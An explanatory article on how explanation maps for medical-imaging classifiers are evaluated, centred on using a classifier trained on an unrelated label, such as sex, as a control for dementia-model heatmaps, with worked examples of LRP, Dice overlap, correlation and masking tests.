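# Classifiers trained on an unrelated label as controls for explanation maps in medical imaging

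## What is an explanation map, and why does it need a control?

An explanation map, also called a heatmap, saliency map or relevance map, is an image the same size as a medical scan. Each pixel, or voxel in three dimensions, has a score for its contribution to a model's output. The model is usually a convolutional neural network, which applies small grids of numbers, called filters, at every position of the scan. The strengths of the filters' responses form a new image, which is the input to the next layer of filters. After several layers, a final step combines the responses into one score for the scan. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until these scores fit the diagnoses of the example patients. Each training scan comes with one diagnosis but no marks showing where the disease is.

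Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, trained a network of this kind to separate people with dementia from healthy controls. The network takes a brain MRI of 167 × 212 × 160 voxels, about 5.7 million numbers, and returns only the probability of dementia, which is of little use to a doctor by itself. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, give the example of a scan that a network assigns to Alzheimer's disease with a probability of 89%. They write that this figure alone gives a medical expert no basis for treatment. They then add a heatmap with high scores in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that Alzheimer's disease is known to damage, and conclude that the expert can now make a much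 more informed decision. Whether the heatmap justifies that conclusion depends on how it was computed and what else could have produced it.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method uses the gradient. For each voxel, it measures how much the score for a class would change if that voxel became very slightly brighter. This is the derivative of the score $S$ with respect to the image $x$, or $\partial S/\partial x$, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all voxels. The resulting maps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may be because the derivative varies sharply between images that look identical to a person. It proposes adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient map, repeating with fresh noise, and averaging the maps. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range gave the best-looking maps, and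 using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. Averaging does not fix a second weakness, saturation. A feature may already have raised the score so much that a small change to the feature makes no difference, so its gradient is close to zero even though the feature matters a great deal.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to larger structures and their responses still have a position in the image. The grid of responses from filter $k$ is its feature map, $A^k$. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions, which gives each filter one weight, $\alpha_k$. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero, keeping only what raises the score.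 The resulting map is coarse because it has the resolution of the last layer. In the networks the paper describes, that layer is a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method in both dementia studies above, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It takes the output score as a fixed total, divides it among the neurons of the layer below, divides their shares among the layer below that, and continues down to the voxels. The shares in every layer add up to the same total, a property called conservation. The basic rule is

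$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron $j$. A neuron that supplied half of $j$'s input gets half of $j$'s relevance.

A network with two neurons illustrates the arithmetic. Its input is a "scan" of two voxels with brightness 2 and 1. Their weights into neuron A are 1 and 2, so A's activation is 2 + 2 = 4. Their weights into neuron B are 2 and −1, so B's activation is 4 − 1 = 3. The output is twice A's activation plus B's, which gives a score of 8 + 3 = 11. Neuron A therefore starts with a relevance of 8 and B with 3, and the rule divides these between the voxels as follows.

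| | Relevance to share | To voxel 1 | To voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8 | 2/4 of 8 = 4 | 2/4 of 8 = 4 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 4/3 of 3 = 4 | −1/3 of 3 = −1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The voxels end with 8 and 3, which again add up to 11. Voxel 2 loses a point because it lowered B's activation. The fraction in the rule becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Practical versions therefore either add a small constant to the denominator, which makes conservation inexact, or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

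The gradient in the same little network is 4 for voxel 1 and 3 for voxel 2. A gradient map would show them as nearly equal, while LRP gives voxel 1 almost three quarters of the credit. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. According to Böhle and colleagues, a gradient method finds the voxels whose change would alter the outcome most, and LRP finds the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient. A sound definition also does not guarantee a good map. On brain scans in which researchers knew where the signal lay, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports failures of LRP and Grad-CAM and good results for SmoothGrad.

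### Faithful, plausible, and about the disease

A doctor who sees a bright hippocampus on an explanation map may assume that the map shows what the model used, that it fits medical knowledge of dementia, and that what the model used is part of the disease. One of these can be true while another is false.

The first property is faithfulness and the second is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language software, and it applies unchanged to scans. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. People would work better with this system because they could trust it whenever the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that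 human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

A map can also look implausible when nothing is wrong with the model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that a heatmap reflects how the classifier decides and need not match human intuition, since the classifier may rely on context or on the absence of features. In the dementia study, for example, the regions with the densest relevance were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus, while the hippocampus, which similar studies often find, was absent. Leonardsen and colleagues thought this more likely reflected how the model works than where the disease is. Their network's filters span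 areas larger than these structures, and a network that detects shrinkage may respond more to the gaps around a structure than to the structure itself.

A map can be both faithful and plausible yet highlight a feature that isn't part of the disease. Suppose one hospital scanned most of the dementia patients and another scanned most of the controls, and the two processed their images differently. A trace of the processing would then predict the diagnosis in this dataset. If the classifier relied on this trace, known as a shortcut, a perfectly faithful map would highlight it. The map would also be plausible if the trace happened to be strongest in the temporal lobe.

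### Why a bright hippocampus is weak evidence

For some tasks, an expert can mark the right answer on the scan, as a radiologist does when outlining a tumour, but dementia has no such outline. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* (Martin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a ground truth to pathologies that are complex and differ from patient to patient. The diagnoses in its main dataset rest primarily on clinical, cognitive and functional evaluation and don't routinely use imaging, so the label describes the person without identifying particular voxels. Tissue loss in dementia is also partly local and partly spread over the whole brain. Other neuroimaging tasks have the same problem. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies,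 describes ground truth for explanations as typically unavailable.

Chaszczewicz (2023) observes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the developers of gradient methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM compared their maps mainly by appearance. In a map for dementia, people naturally look for the hippocampus, and finding it bright feels like confirmation.

How strongly a bright hippocampus suggests that a model detects disease-related shrinkage depends on how often the hippocampus would be bright anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hippocampus is bright in the maps of 90 of 100 models that detect the shrinkage and 80 of 100 models that use something else. A bright hippocampus then favours the disease explanation by only 90 to 80. If it were bright for only 10 of the other models, the odds would be nine to one. A map alone does not show how often the hippocampus is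 bright for models that use something else, and there are reasons to fear that this is common. Dementia affects many regions, so a map has many chances to highlight one. Böhle and colleagues found that relevance summed over a region grows with the region's size, which favours large structures whatever their role. They also note that the brains of healthy people receive some relevance for Alzheimer's disease.

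A sensible-looking map can arise without any model. The best-known demonstration is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compares several methods' maps for an object-recognition network with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output was strikingly similar to some of the maps and highlighted features that a viewer could easily take for the reason behind the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias in this situation.

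Adebayo and colleagues also showed why the resemblance arises in a very small network. The network has one 3 × 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring responses are above zero. In a uniform patch of the image, either all nine are above zero or none are, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, only some are above zero, so the gradient changes. The outline of the object therefore appears in the map whether or not the filter has learned anything. They suggest only that the same principle may hold for deep networks.

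Later studies made the comparison more reliable by using artificial images in which the informative pixels are known by design. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, found that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than edge detectors or random scores. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that edge filters did well on synthetic shapes with sharp outlines but failed on artificial brain lesions that lacked clear edges. The shrinkage seen in dementia, however, occurs at the boundaries between tissue and fluid, so a map that merely followed the brain's boundaries would probably highlight many of the damaged areas.

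### Three ways to put a number on a map

Researchers can calculate how plausible an explanation map is instead of judging it by eye. They compare it with a reference map, which shows where earlier studies found that the disease changes the organ.

**Dice overlap** compares two regions. The researcher keeps only the highest-scoring voxels of each map, counts the voxels that the two selections share, doubles that count, and divides by the sum of the two sizes:

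$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the explanation map keeps 100 voxels, the reference map keeps 200, and they share 60, the Dice overlap is 2 × 60 / (100 + 200) = 0.40. The overlap is 0 when the maps share no voxels and 1 when they are identical. The formula that Leonardsen and colleagues print lacks the factor of 2, which would halve every value but leave the ranking of maps unchanged. The result depends heavily on how much each map keeps. Two unrelated maps that each cover a fifth of the brain will have an overlap of about 0.20 by chance, and two that each cover half will have an overlap of about 0.50.

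**Normalized cross-correlation** needs no cut-off. It is the ordinary correlation between the two maps, voxel by voxel:

$$\text{nCC} = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \, \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

where $r_i$ and $g_i$ are the scores of voxel $i$ in the explanation map and the reference map, and the bars denote averages. For three voxels with scores 1, 2, 3 in one map and 1, 3, 2 in the other, it is 0.5. Now add three voxels from the empty space around the head, where both maps are zero. The correlation rises to 0.875, although the maps agree no better about the brain than before.

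The **masking test** aims at faithfulness and does without a reference map. Samek and colleagues devised the general form. They replaced the 9 × 9 block of pixels that a map scored highest with random values, ran the altered image through the network, went on to the next block, and continued for up to 100 blocks. If the map has found what the network relies on, the prediction should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over all steps:

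$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} (f_0 - f_k)$$

with $f_0$ the original prediction, $f_k$ the prediction after $k$ steps and $L$ the number of steps. A prediction that starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 has fallen by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so the AOPC is 0.30. Samek and colleagues also count the untouched image as a step with a fall of zero, which would make it 0.225, so values from different studies are not always comparable.

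Masking an image with a block of noise makes it unlike anything in ordinary training data, and Munroe and colleagues caution that the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Leonardsen and colleagues, who covered cubes of 15 × 15 × 15 voxels in 20 rounds, tried to guard against this by adding similar boxes of noise to the scans during training. There is also no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of its examples are the fall in the score after deleting the highlighted features and the fall after deleting everything else. These might conflict on a brain scan if shrinkage on either side of the brain is enough for a diagnosis and the map marks only the left side. The map passes the test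 of deleting everything else, because the left side alone sustains the prediction, but fails the test of deleting the highlighted features, because the right side still sustains it.

A Dice overlap of 0.40 would be impressive if a map with no information about dementia scored 0.10 against the same reference, but not if that map scored 0.38. The same is true of a correlation or an AOPC. The disease model's map therefore needs a comparison map made from the same scans with the same explanation method, so that anatomy and method can contribute equally to both. One way to make such a map is to randomize the model's weights or its training labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A network that has learned something real about the same brains other than the disease would provide a more demanding comparison.

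## What does an unrelated classifier test that random controls do not?

A dementia model's map can reflect the edges of the scan, patterns added by the explanation method, and features that would help a trained network with almost any task on the same scans, such as the size of the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). The rest of the map comes from features the network learned because they separate patients from healthy people.

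A null baseline is a comparison map that should carry no disease information. How much the disease model's lead over it means depends on what the baseline lacks. An untrained network lacks everything that training produces, not only disease features. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disease map correlates with the reference map at 0.50, an untrained network's map at 0.20 and a sex classifier's map at 0.45. The disease map scores 0.30 higher than the untrained network's map, but the sex classifier's map scores 0.25 higher, so a network can gain most of the disease map's lead without learning anything about dementia.

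### Five baselines, from least to most realistic

Leonardsen and colleagues compared their dementia maps with three baselines: scrambled images, random weights and a sex classifier. They considered the sex classifier the most realistic. Two other controls, shuffled labels and a partly reset network, fall between the random baselines and the sex classifier in realism.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | What the disease map rules out by clearly beating it |
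|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled images | The trained disease model and the explanation method | The anatomy | The model or method favours the disease regions whatever the input |
| Random weights | The scans, network design and explanation method | Everything learned | Brightness, edges and the method suffice for the match |
| Shuffled labels | The same, plus training on the scans | The link between scan and diagnosis | Fitting a network to these scans suffices, even if it only memorises them |
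| Pretrained network with its adapted layers reset | The scans, the method and features learned from earlier data | Everything learned from the disease dataset | Features from the earlier training suffice |
| Unrelated classifier | The scans, network design, method and training on a real label | The diagnosis as the thing to predict | Features that help with another real task on these scans suffice |

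Leonardsen and colleagues made the scrambled images by replacing each scan with random noise that had the same average and spread of brightness, then gave them to the dementia model. They expected the relevance to be distributed evenly over the image. This baseline is easy to beat, since any map that follows the anatomy at all will probably do so.

The random-weights control keeps the scan intact but replaces the dementia model with an untrained network of the same design. Leonardsen and colleagues expected the resulting maps to follow the brightness of the voxels. The two-voxel network from the previous section shows why. Its gradients were 4 and 3, and its voxels had brightness 2 and 1. Multiplying gradient by brightness gives 8 and 3, the same shares that LRP assigned. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that basic LRP equals this product in a common type of network, if the neurons have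 no constant offsets. Random weights scramble the gradient but leave the brightness unchanged, so brightness still affects the map. The equality is not exact for the LRP rules used in the dementia study, so it is only a rough guide there.

An unrelated classifier, like a dementia model, has to find features that recur across people and still work on new scans. None of the random controls reproduces this. A network trained on shuffled labels does learn something from the scans, but the researcher assigns the diagnoses at random before training, so the network can only memorise which scan got which label.

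The order of the two middle baselines is debatable. A network with shuffled labels has trained on brain scans but learned nothing general from them, while a pretrained network has general features, but they may come from photographs.

### What the randomization tests found

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the tests with random weights and shuffled labels in 2018 to examine explanation methods. They reasoned that maps that hardly change when a network loses what it has learned cannot explain what it learned. They ran the tests on Inception v3, an object-recognition network, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

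In the weight test, the researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they compared the new map with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network they randomized. Two other methods, including the product of gradient and input, had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after many steps, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. The correlation returned when the researchers ignored the signs.

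In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. As a medical example, they wrote that if a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map did not explain the relation between scan and diagnosis.

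The 2018 tests check whether two maps differ from each other, while the dementia study measures which of two maps is closer to a reference map. Two maps may differ in most voxels and still cover the hippocampus equally well. A method can therefore pass the 2018 tests and still produce a disease map that matches the reference for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Also, if a method passes with one network, that does not mean it will pass with another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They randomized the weights and scored by eye how much the maps changed for 15 detections. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with one network, 5 with another and 1 with the third, whose maps showed a checkerboard pattern after randomization. They concluded that the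 outcome depends more on the network than on the explanation method. A baseline for a dementia model should therefore use the same network design as that model.

### What survives when researchers randomize a network

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly in the weight test, but in a masking test on 1,000 photographs they identified the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than several gradient methods did. Some of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but anyone can check the arguments behind their explanations.

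Noisy maps can do well on the weight test because it scores a method by how much its maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score under a common measure of visual similarity. Low similarity can therefore mean that the method depends on what the network learned, or only that its maps are noisy.

The other explanation is the order of randomization. The test starts at the output, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it, and these layers already determine much of the map. If they do not respond to a patch of the image, no layer above them can make that patch affect the output. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of an object-recognition network and randomized the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not the surface of a lake.

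Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential under random weights. If every response in one group of neurons is at least ten times as strong as any in another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron above them is at most about 3%, according to the formula of Binder and colleagues. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer that such a connection bypassed, the network's outputs remained correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

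They recommend the weight test only for checking whether randomization affects a map at all, and reject it as a way to rank methods. They also object that a randomized network is not a plausible model of its training data, so it is unclear which practical property of a working model the test measures. Leonardsen and colleagues avoided the problem of surviving layers by using a network that had never been trained. The plausibility objection still applies to that network, but not to an unrelated classifier, which is a working model.

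Resetting only part of a network raises the question of what learning remains. In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort brain scans into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They started with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, kept its 86 million weights unchanged throughout, and trained about 3.5 million additional weights on brain scans. To check their explanation maps, they reset the weights that adapt the network to brain scans and those of the final classification step, then recomputed the maps for 30 participants from one of five test groups. The average map of the reset model had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with that of the trained model. Lepcha and colleagues conclude that their maps reflect what the model learned during adaptation and not image contrast alone.

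It is reasonable to conclude that features from photographs, together with the contrast of the scans, do not reproduce the trained map. But a model adapted to predict sex might differ from the reset model just as much, so the figure of 0.22 cannot show that the adaptation had to do with Alzheimer's disease. Noise in the maps could also have lowered it. The figure does not measure how well the reset model's map would match the known disease regions.

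Other results in the same paper show why these gaps matter. The ventricles received 2.82 times the relevance that their size would predict in participants with Alzheimer's disease, and 2.50 times in healthy participants. The hippocampus received 1.74 and 1.47 times the predicted relevance, respectively. Both structures received more relevance in Alzheimer's disease, as expected, but the model evidently uses them in both groups. Relevance was also concentrated in the ventricles for all seven image-based models in the comparison, including one that distinguished the stages poorly.

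Martin and colleagues propose treating explanation methods as reviewers and prediction models as sources of evidence. In their framework, similar maps from several methods and models strengthen the case for the highlighted regions. However, the maps could also be similar because every model saw the same anatomy. If all the models predict dementia, their agreement cannot show whether the similarity comes from the dementia label or the shared anatomy. Adding a model trained on a different label can help distinguish the two.

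The features that a partial reset keeps also depend on the earlier training. The dementia model of Leonardsen and colleagues started from a network that estimated people's age from brain scans. Resetting the model to that point would leave it sensitive to age-related shrinkage, which overlaps with the shrinkage in dementia. Such a baseline could therefore match the disease regions well.

### Two labels for the same images

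Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, came close to the idea of an unrelated classifier while defending guided backpropagation. They argued that Adebayo and colleagues had chosen images on which a good method could fail their test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit just because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the answer. The maps for the two networks then look alike even if the explanation method works perfectly.

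They put this in terms of cause and effect. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers use to compare the maps. A comparison on a single task therefore mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the task. To separate them, Yona and Greenfeld average over all tasks to which an image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

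Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $S(x; M')$ is the map for an untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. If the difference is near zero for one task and large for another, the method depends on the network.

To find such a task, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. They then applied guided backpropagation to complete digits. The maps from trained and untrained networks clearly differed, whereas they had been almost the same when the task was to name the digit.

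Yona and Greenfeld's next experiment is the close precedent for using an unrelated classifier as a control. To each image of a digit, they randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy on new images. They then used guided backpropagation and the plain gradient to compute maps of the same images for both networks and for an untrained one. With either method, the shape network's map highlighted the shape, the digit network's map highlighted the digit, and both looked different from the untrained network's map.

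The digit network is an unrelated classifier for the shape task. It was trained on the same images and learned something real about them, but its label is independent of the shape. If the maps from both networks had highlighted the shape, that would not have been evidence of what the shape network had learned. The comparison with the untrained network could not have revealed this, because it would only have shown that training changes the map.

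In a third experiment, Yona and Greenfeld combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, at random positions in each image. Only one photograph determined the label, and it always came from the same group of five categories. They adapted a pretrained network to this task until it classified about 77% of new images correctly. In the examples they show, its maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label. Maps from an untrained network highlighted both photographs, and so did maps from the control added in this experiment, the pretrained network before adaptation.

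Yona and Greenfeld judged all of these maps by eye. That was easy because a digit and a rectangle are separate objects, and only one of them could lead to high accuracy. Sex and dementia both affect brain tissue, and they may affect it in the same places. A comparison on brain scans therefore needs a numerical score and a reference map.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already quantified such a comparison. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, producing 100,000 images with ten kinds of object in ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not harm the scene network's. Removing the scenes had the opposite effect. These tests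 confirmed, without using any explanation map, what each network relied on.

Their model contrast score is the average relevance of the object's pixels for the object network minus that for the scene network:

$$\text{MCS} = G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{object}}) - G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Yang and Kim preferred this difference to a test of whether the scene network's map gives the object a low score. A useless method that scores every pixel as zero would pass that test, and scores from two methods may be on different scales. Yang and Kim knew which network needed the objects, and used the score to judge explanation methods. The researchers in the dementia study instead rely on the explanation method and use the difference between maps to judge what the disease model has learned.

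### The argument and its assumptions

The case for the control has five steps.

1. The disease model's map matches the reference map to some degree.
2. Image structure, artefacts of the explanation method, generally useful features and disease features can all contribute to that match.
3. An unrelated classifier with the same scans, network design and explanation method has all of these contributions except the disease features.
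4. If its map matches the reference map just as well, the match is no evidence that the disease model uses disease features.
5. If the disease model's map matches clearly better, the shared contributions do not explain its lead, and something connected with the diagnosis probably does.

A model can use disease features that its map does not show, so step 4 does not imply that the disease model ignores the disease. In step 5, "something connected with the diagnosis" includes shortcuts as well as the disease.

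The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that the label has little to do with the disease in the training scans. Yang and Kim showed how easily a feature can become relevant to a label by accident. When they pasted dogs into every bamboo forest and no other scene, the scene network learned to rely on them, and removing the dogs lowered its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene contained dogs, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. If most of the patients in a dementia dataset were women, a sex classifier could learn to use brain shrinkage in the same way.

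Step 3 also assumes that the unrelated classifier has learned its own task well. If it hasn't, it is little better than a network with random weights. Both networks were highly accurate in the experiments of Yona and Greenfeld and of Yang and Kim. But even two accurate networks may learn different general features, because the label influences which features are useful.

The separation into four contributions is only approximate, because networks are not linear and a map is therefore not a simple sum of parts. Binder and colleagues split a network's output into a part that randomization changes and a part that it leaves alone, but they had to treat the upper layers as linear to do so. Dementia complicates the separation further because it changes the structure of the image. Leonardsen and colleagues computed all their average maps from the scans of patients, whose ventricles are often enlarged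 and therefore have longer edges. A sex classifier's map may highlight those edges even though the classifier does not use them to detect dementia. Using that map as a control then treats part of the visible disease as mere image structure, which makes it harder for the disease model to outperform the control.

A more realistic baseline is not necessarily harder to beat. In the dementia study, the sex classifier's map correlated with the reference map at 0.41, and the untrained network's map at 0.40. Comparison with the sex classifier was still useful because it could rule out explanations that comparison with the untrained network could not.

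Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning when they use negative controls. Suppose a study finds that vaccinated older people are less likely to die of influenza. If they are also less likely to break a leg, which the vaccine cannot prevent, then they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues set out in 2010. The exposure under study must not affect the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Broken legs meet these conditions if general health affects both the risk of a fracture and the risk of dying from influenza.

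Scrambled images and random weights have almost no link with the disease, but they share fewer biases with the disease classifier, because a network that has learned nothing cannot have the biases that come from learning. An unrelated classifier shares more of those biases, but its lack of connection with the disease is less certain.

An unrelated classifier also shares the weaknesses of negative controls. *Negative controls* (2023) points out that a control can show an association for reasons that do not affect the main result, and that two opposing biases can cancel out so that the control shows no association. Likewise, a sex classifier's map might score well because sex differences lie near the disease regions. It might also score poorly because noise hides the general features it shares with the disease model, and the disease model would then outscore it too easily.

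## How was a sex classifier used as a control in a dementia study?

Leonardsen and colleagues wanted to build a tool that shows doctors where a patient's brain looks abnormal and how this changes from year to year. As one of several checks, they compared the tool's maps with those of a sex classifier. How much this comparison proves depends on who was in the dataset and how the researchers turned scans into maps and scored them.

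### The patients and the two classifiers

The dataset combined MRI scans from seven sources and included 854 patients with dementia, aged 47 to 95, most of whom had probable Alzheimer's disease. The researchers grouped people by scanning site, sex and ten-year age band, then drew as many healthy controls as patients from each group. The patients and the controls each included 401 women and 453 men. The mean age was 74.8 years for patients and 75.1 for controls.

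Because of this matching, knowing a person's sex does not help to predict dementia in the dataset, or vice versa. Some dementia datasets are not balanced in this way. In the main training data of Martin and colleagues, for example, 66% of the healthy participants were women, but only 51% of those with Alzheimer's disease. A sex classifier trained on those scans could use signs of dementia as evidence that a person is a man.

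The dementia classifier was a convolutional network with six blocks of layers and about three million weights. It started from an age-estimating network, which had been trained on 34,285 scans according to the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Leonardsen and colleagues kept the learning rate low to preserve what that network had learned. They split the participants into five groups. For each group, they trained networks on three of the others, used the fourth to choose among 24 combinations of settings, and tested the chosen network on the group left out. Every patient's prediction and map therefore came from a network trained and chosen without that patient's data. The accuracy was 85%, and the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.908, which means that a randomly chosen patient scored higher than a randomly chosen control about 91% of the time.

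For the sex classifier, the researchers used only one of the five splits and kept the settings that had worked best for dementia in that split, without separate tuning. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.956 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 89.4%, so it had clearly learned its task, as a control of this kind must. The researchers called it the most realistic of their three baselines because its maps should highlight anatomy that varies between people and predicts sex but has minimal association with dementia.

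The dementia maps were averaged over five networks, while the sex maps came from only one. Averaging cancels some of the patterns specific to each network. Suppose each network's average map is the sum of a common pattern and an equally strong pattern of its own. One network's map would then correlate with the common pattern at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the average of five at $1/\sqrt{1.2}$, or 0.91. The real effect was probably smaller, because the five networks had the same starting weights and overlapping training data. Still, the difference in the number of networks could explain part of the dementia map's lead.

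Leonardsen and colleagues also do not state whether the sex classifier started from the age network. If it did, both classifiers began with the same features for detecting an ageing brain. If it started from random weights, the dementia classifier had an extra source of features that respond to shrinkage, and the comparison cannot show which of its features came from training on dementia patients and which came from the age network.

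### From a scan to an average map

The researchers made all the maps with LRP, using different rules for different layers. At the output they used the basic rule with a small constant in the denominator. For the middle layers they used a rule that shares out positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hj})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hj})^-}\right) R_j$$

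The plus and minus signs mean that only positive or only negative contributions count. In the two-voxel network from the first section, the basic rule divided neuron B's relevance of 3 into 4 and −1, with the negative share going to the voxel that lowered the activation. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the voxels get 6 and −3. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they get 3 and 0. Leonardsen and colleagues chose settings that give more weight to positive relevance, meaning evidence for a diagnosis.

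For the two layers closest to the scan, the dementia study used a flat rule that divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of their brightness or weight. If a neuron had a relevance of 3 and two input voxels, each voxel would get 1.5. The flat rule blurs the map and can also spread relevance past the edge of the brain into empty space.

The researchers then removed the function that turns the network's output into a probability, so that scores above zero meant dementia and scores below zero meant no dementia. They aligned each map with a standard template brain and set negative relevance and all relevance outside the brain to zero. They averaged the maps of the 697 patients whom the dementia classifier had correctly identified, 82% of the total. They used the same patients' scans for the sex classifier, the untrained network and the scrambled images.

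This choice keeps the anatomy the same across the four average maps, but it favours the dementia classifier. It excludes every patient for whom that classifier found too little evidence, but the procedure as described does not exclude patients whose sex the other classifier got wrong.

### The map of known disease regions

The reference map came from a method that Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) had used to score explanation maps in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*. The method draws on studies that use voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of tissue in patients and healthy people at each point of the brain. These studies publish the coordinates of the points where the groups differ most, and an activation likelihood estimation (ALE) meta-analysis combines the coordinates from many experiments.

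The method replaces each coordinate with a small blurred ball, because its exact position is uncertain. Each experiment then has a map of probabilities, and the combined value at a voxel is the probability that at least one experiment has a true difference there:

$$\text{ALE} = 1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

Two experiments with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined value of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. A permutation test then keeps only clusters that are unlikely to arise from randomly placed coordinates. A high value means many experiments found a difference in the same place. The value does not measure how much tissue is lost, so a region with severe but diffuse shrinkage may score low.

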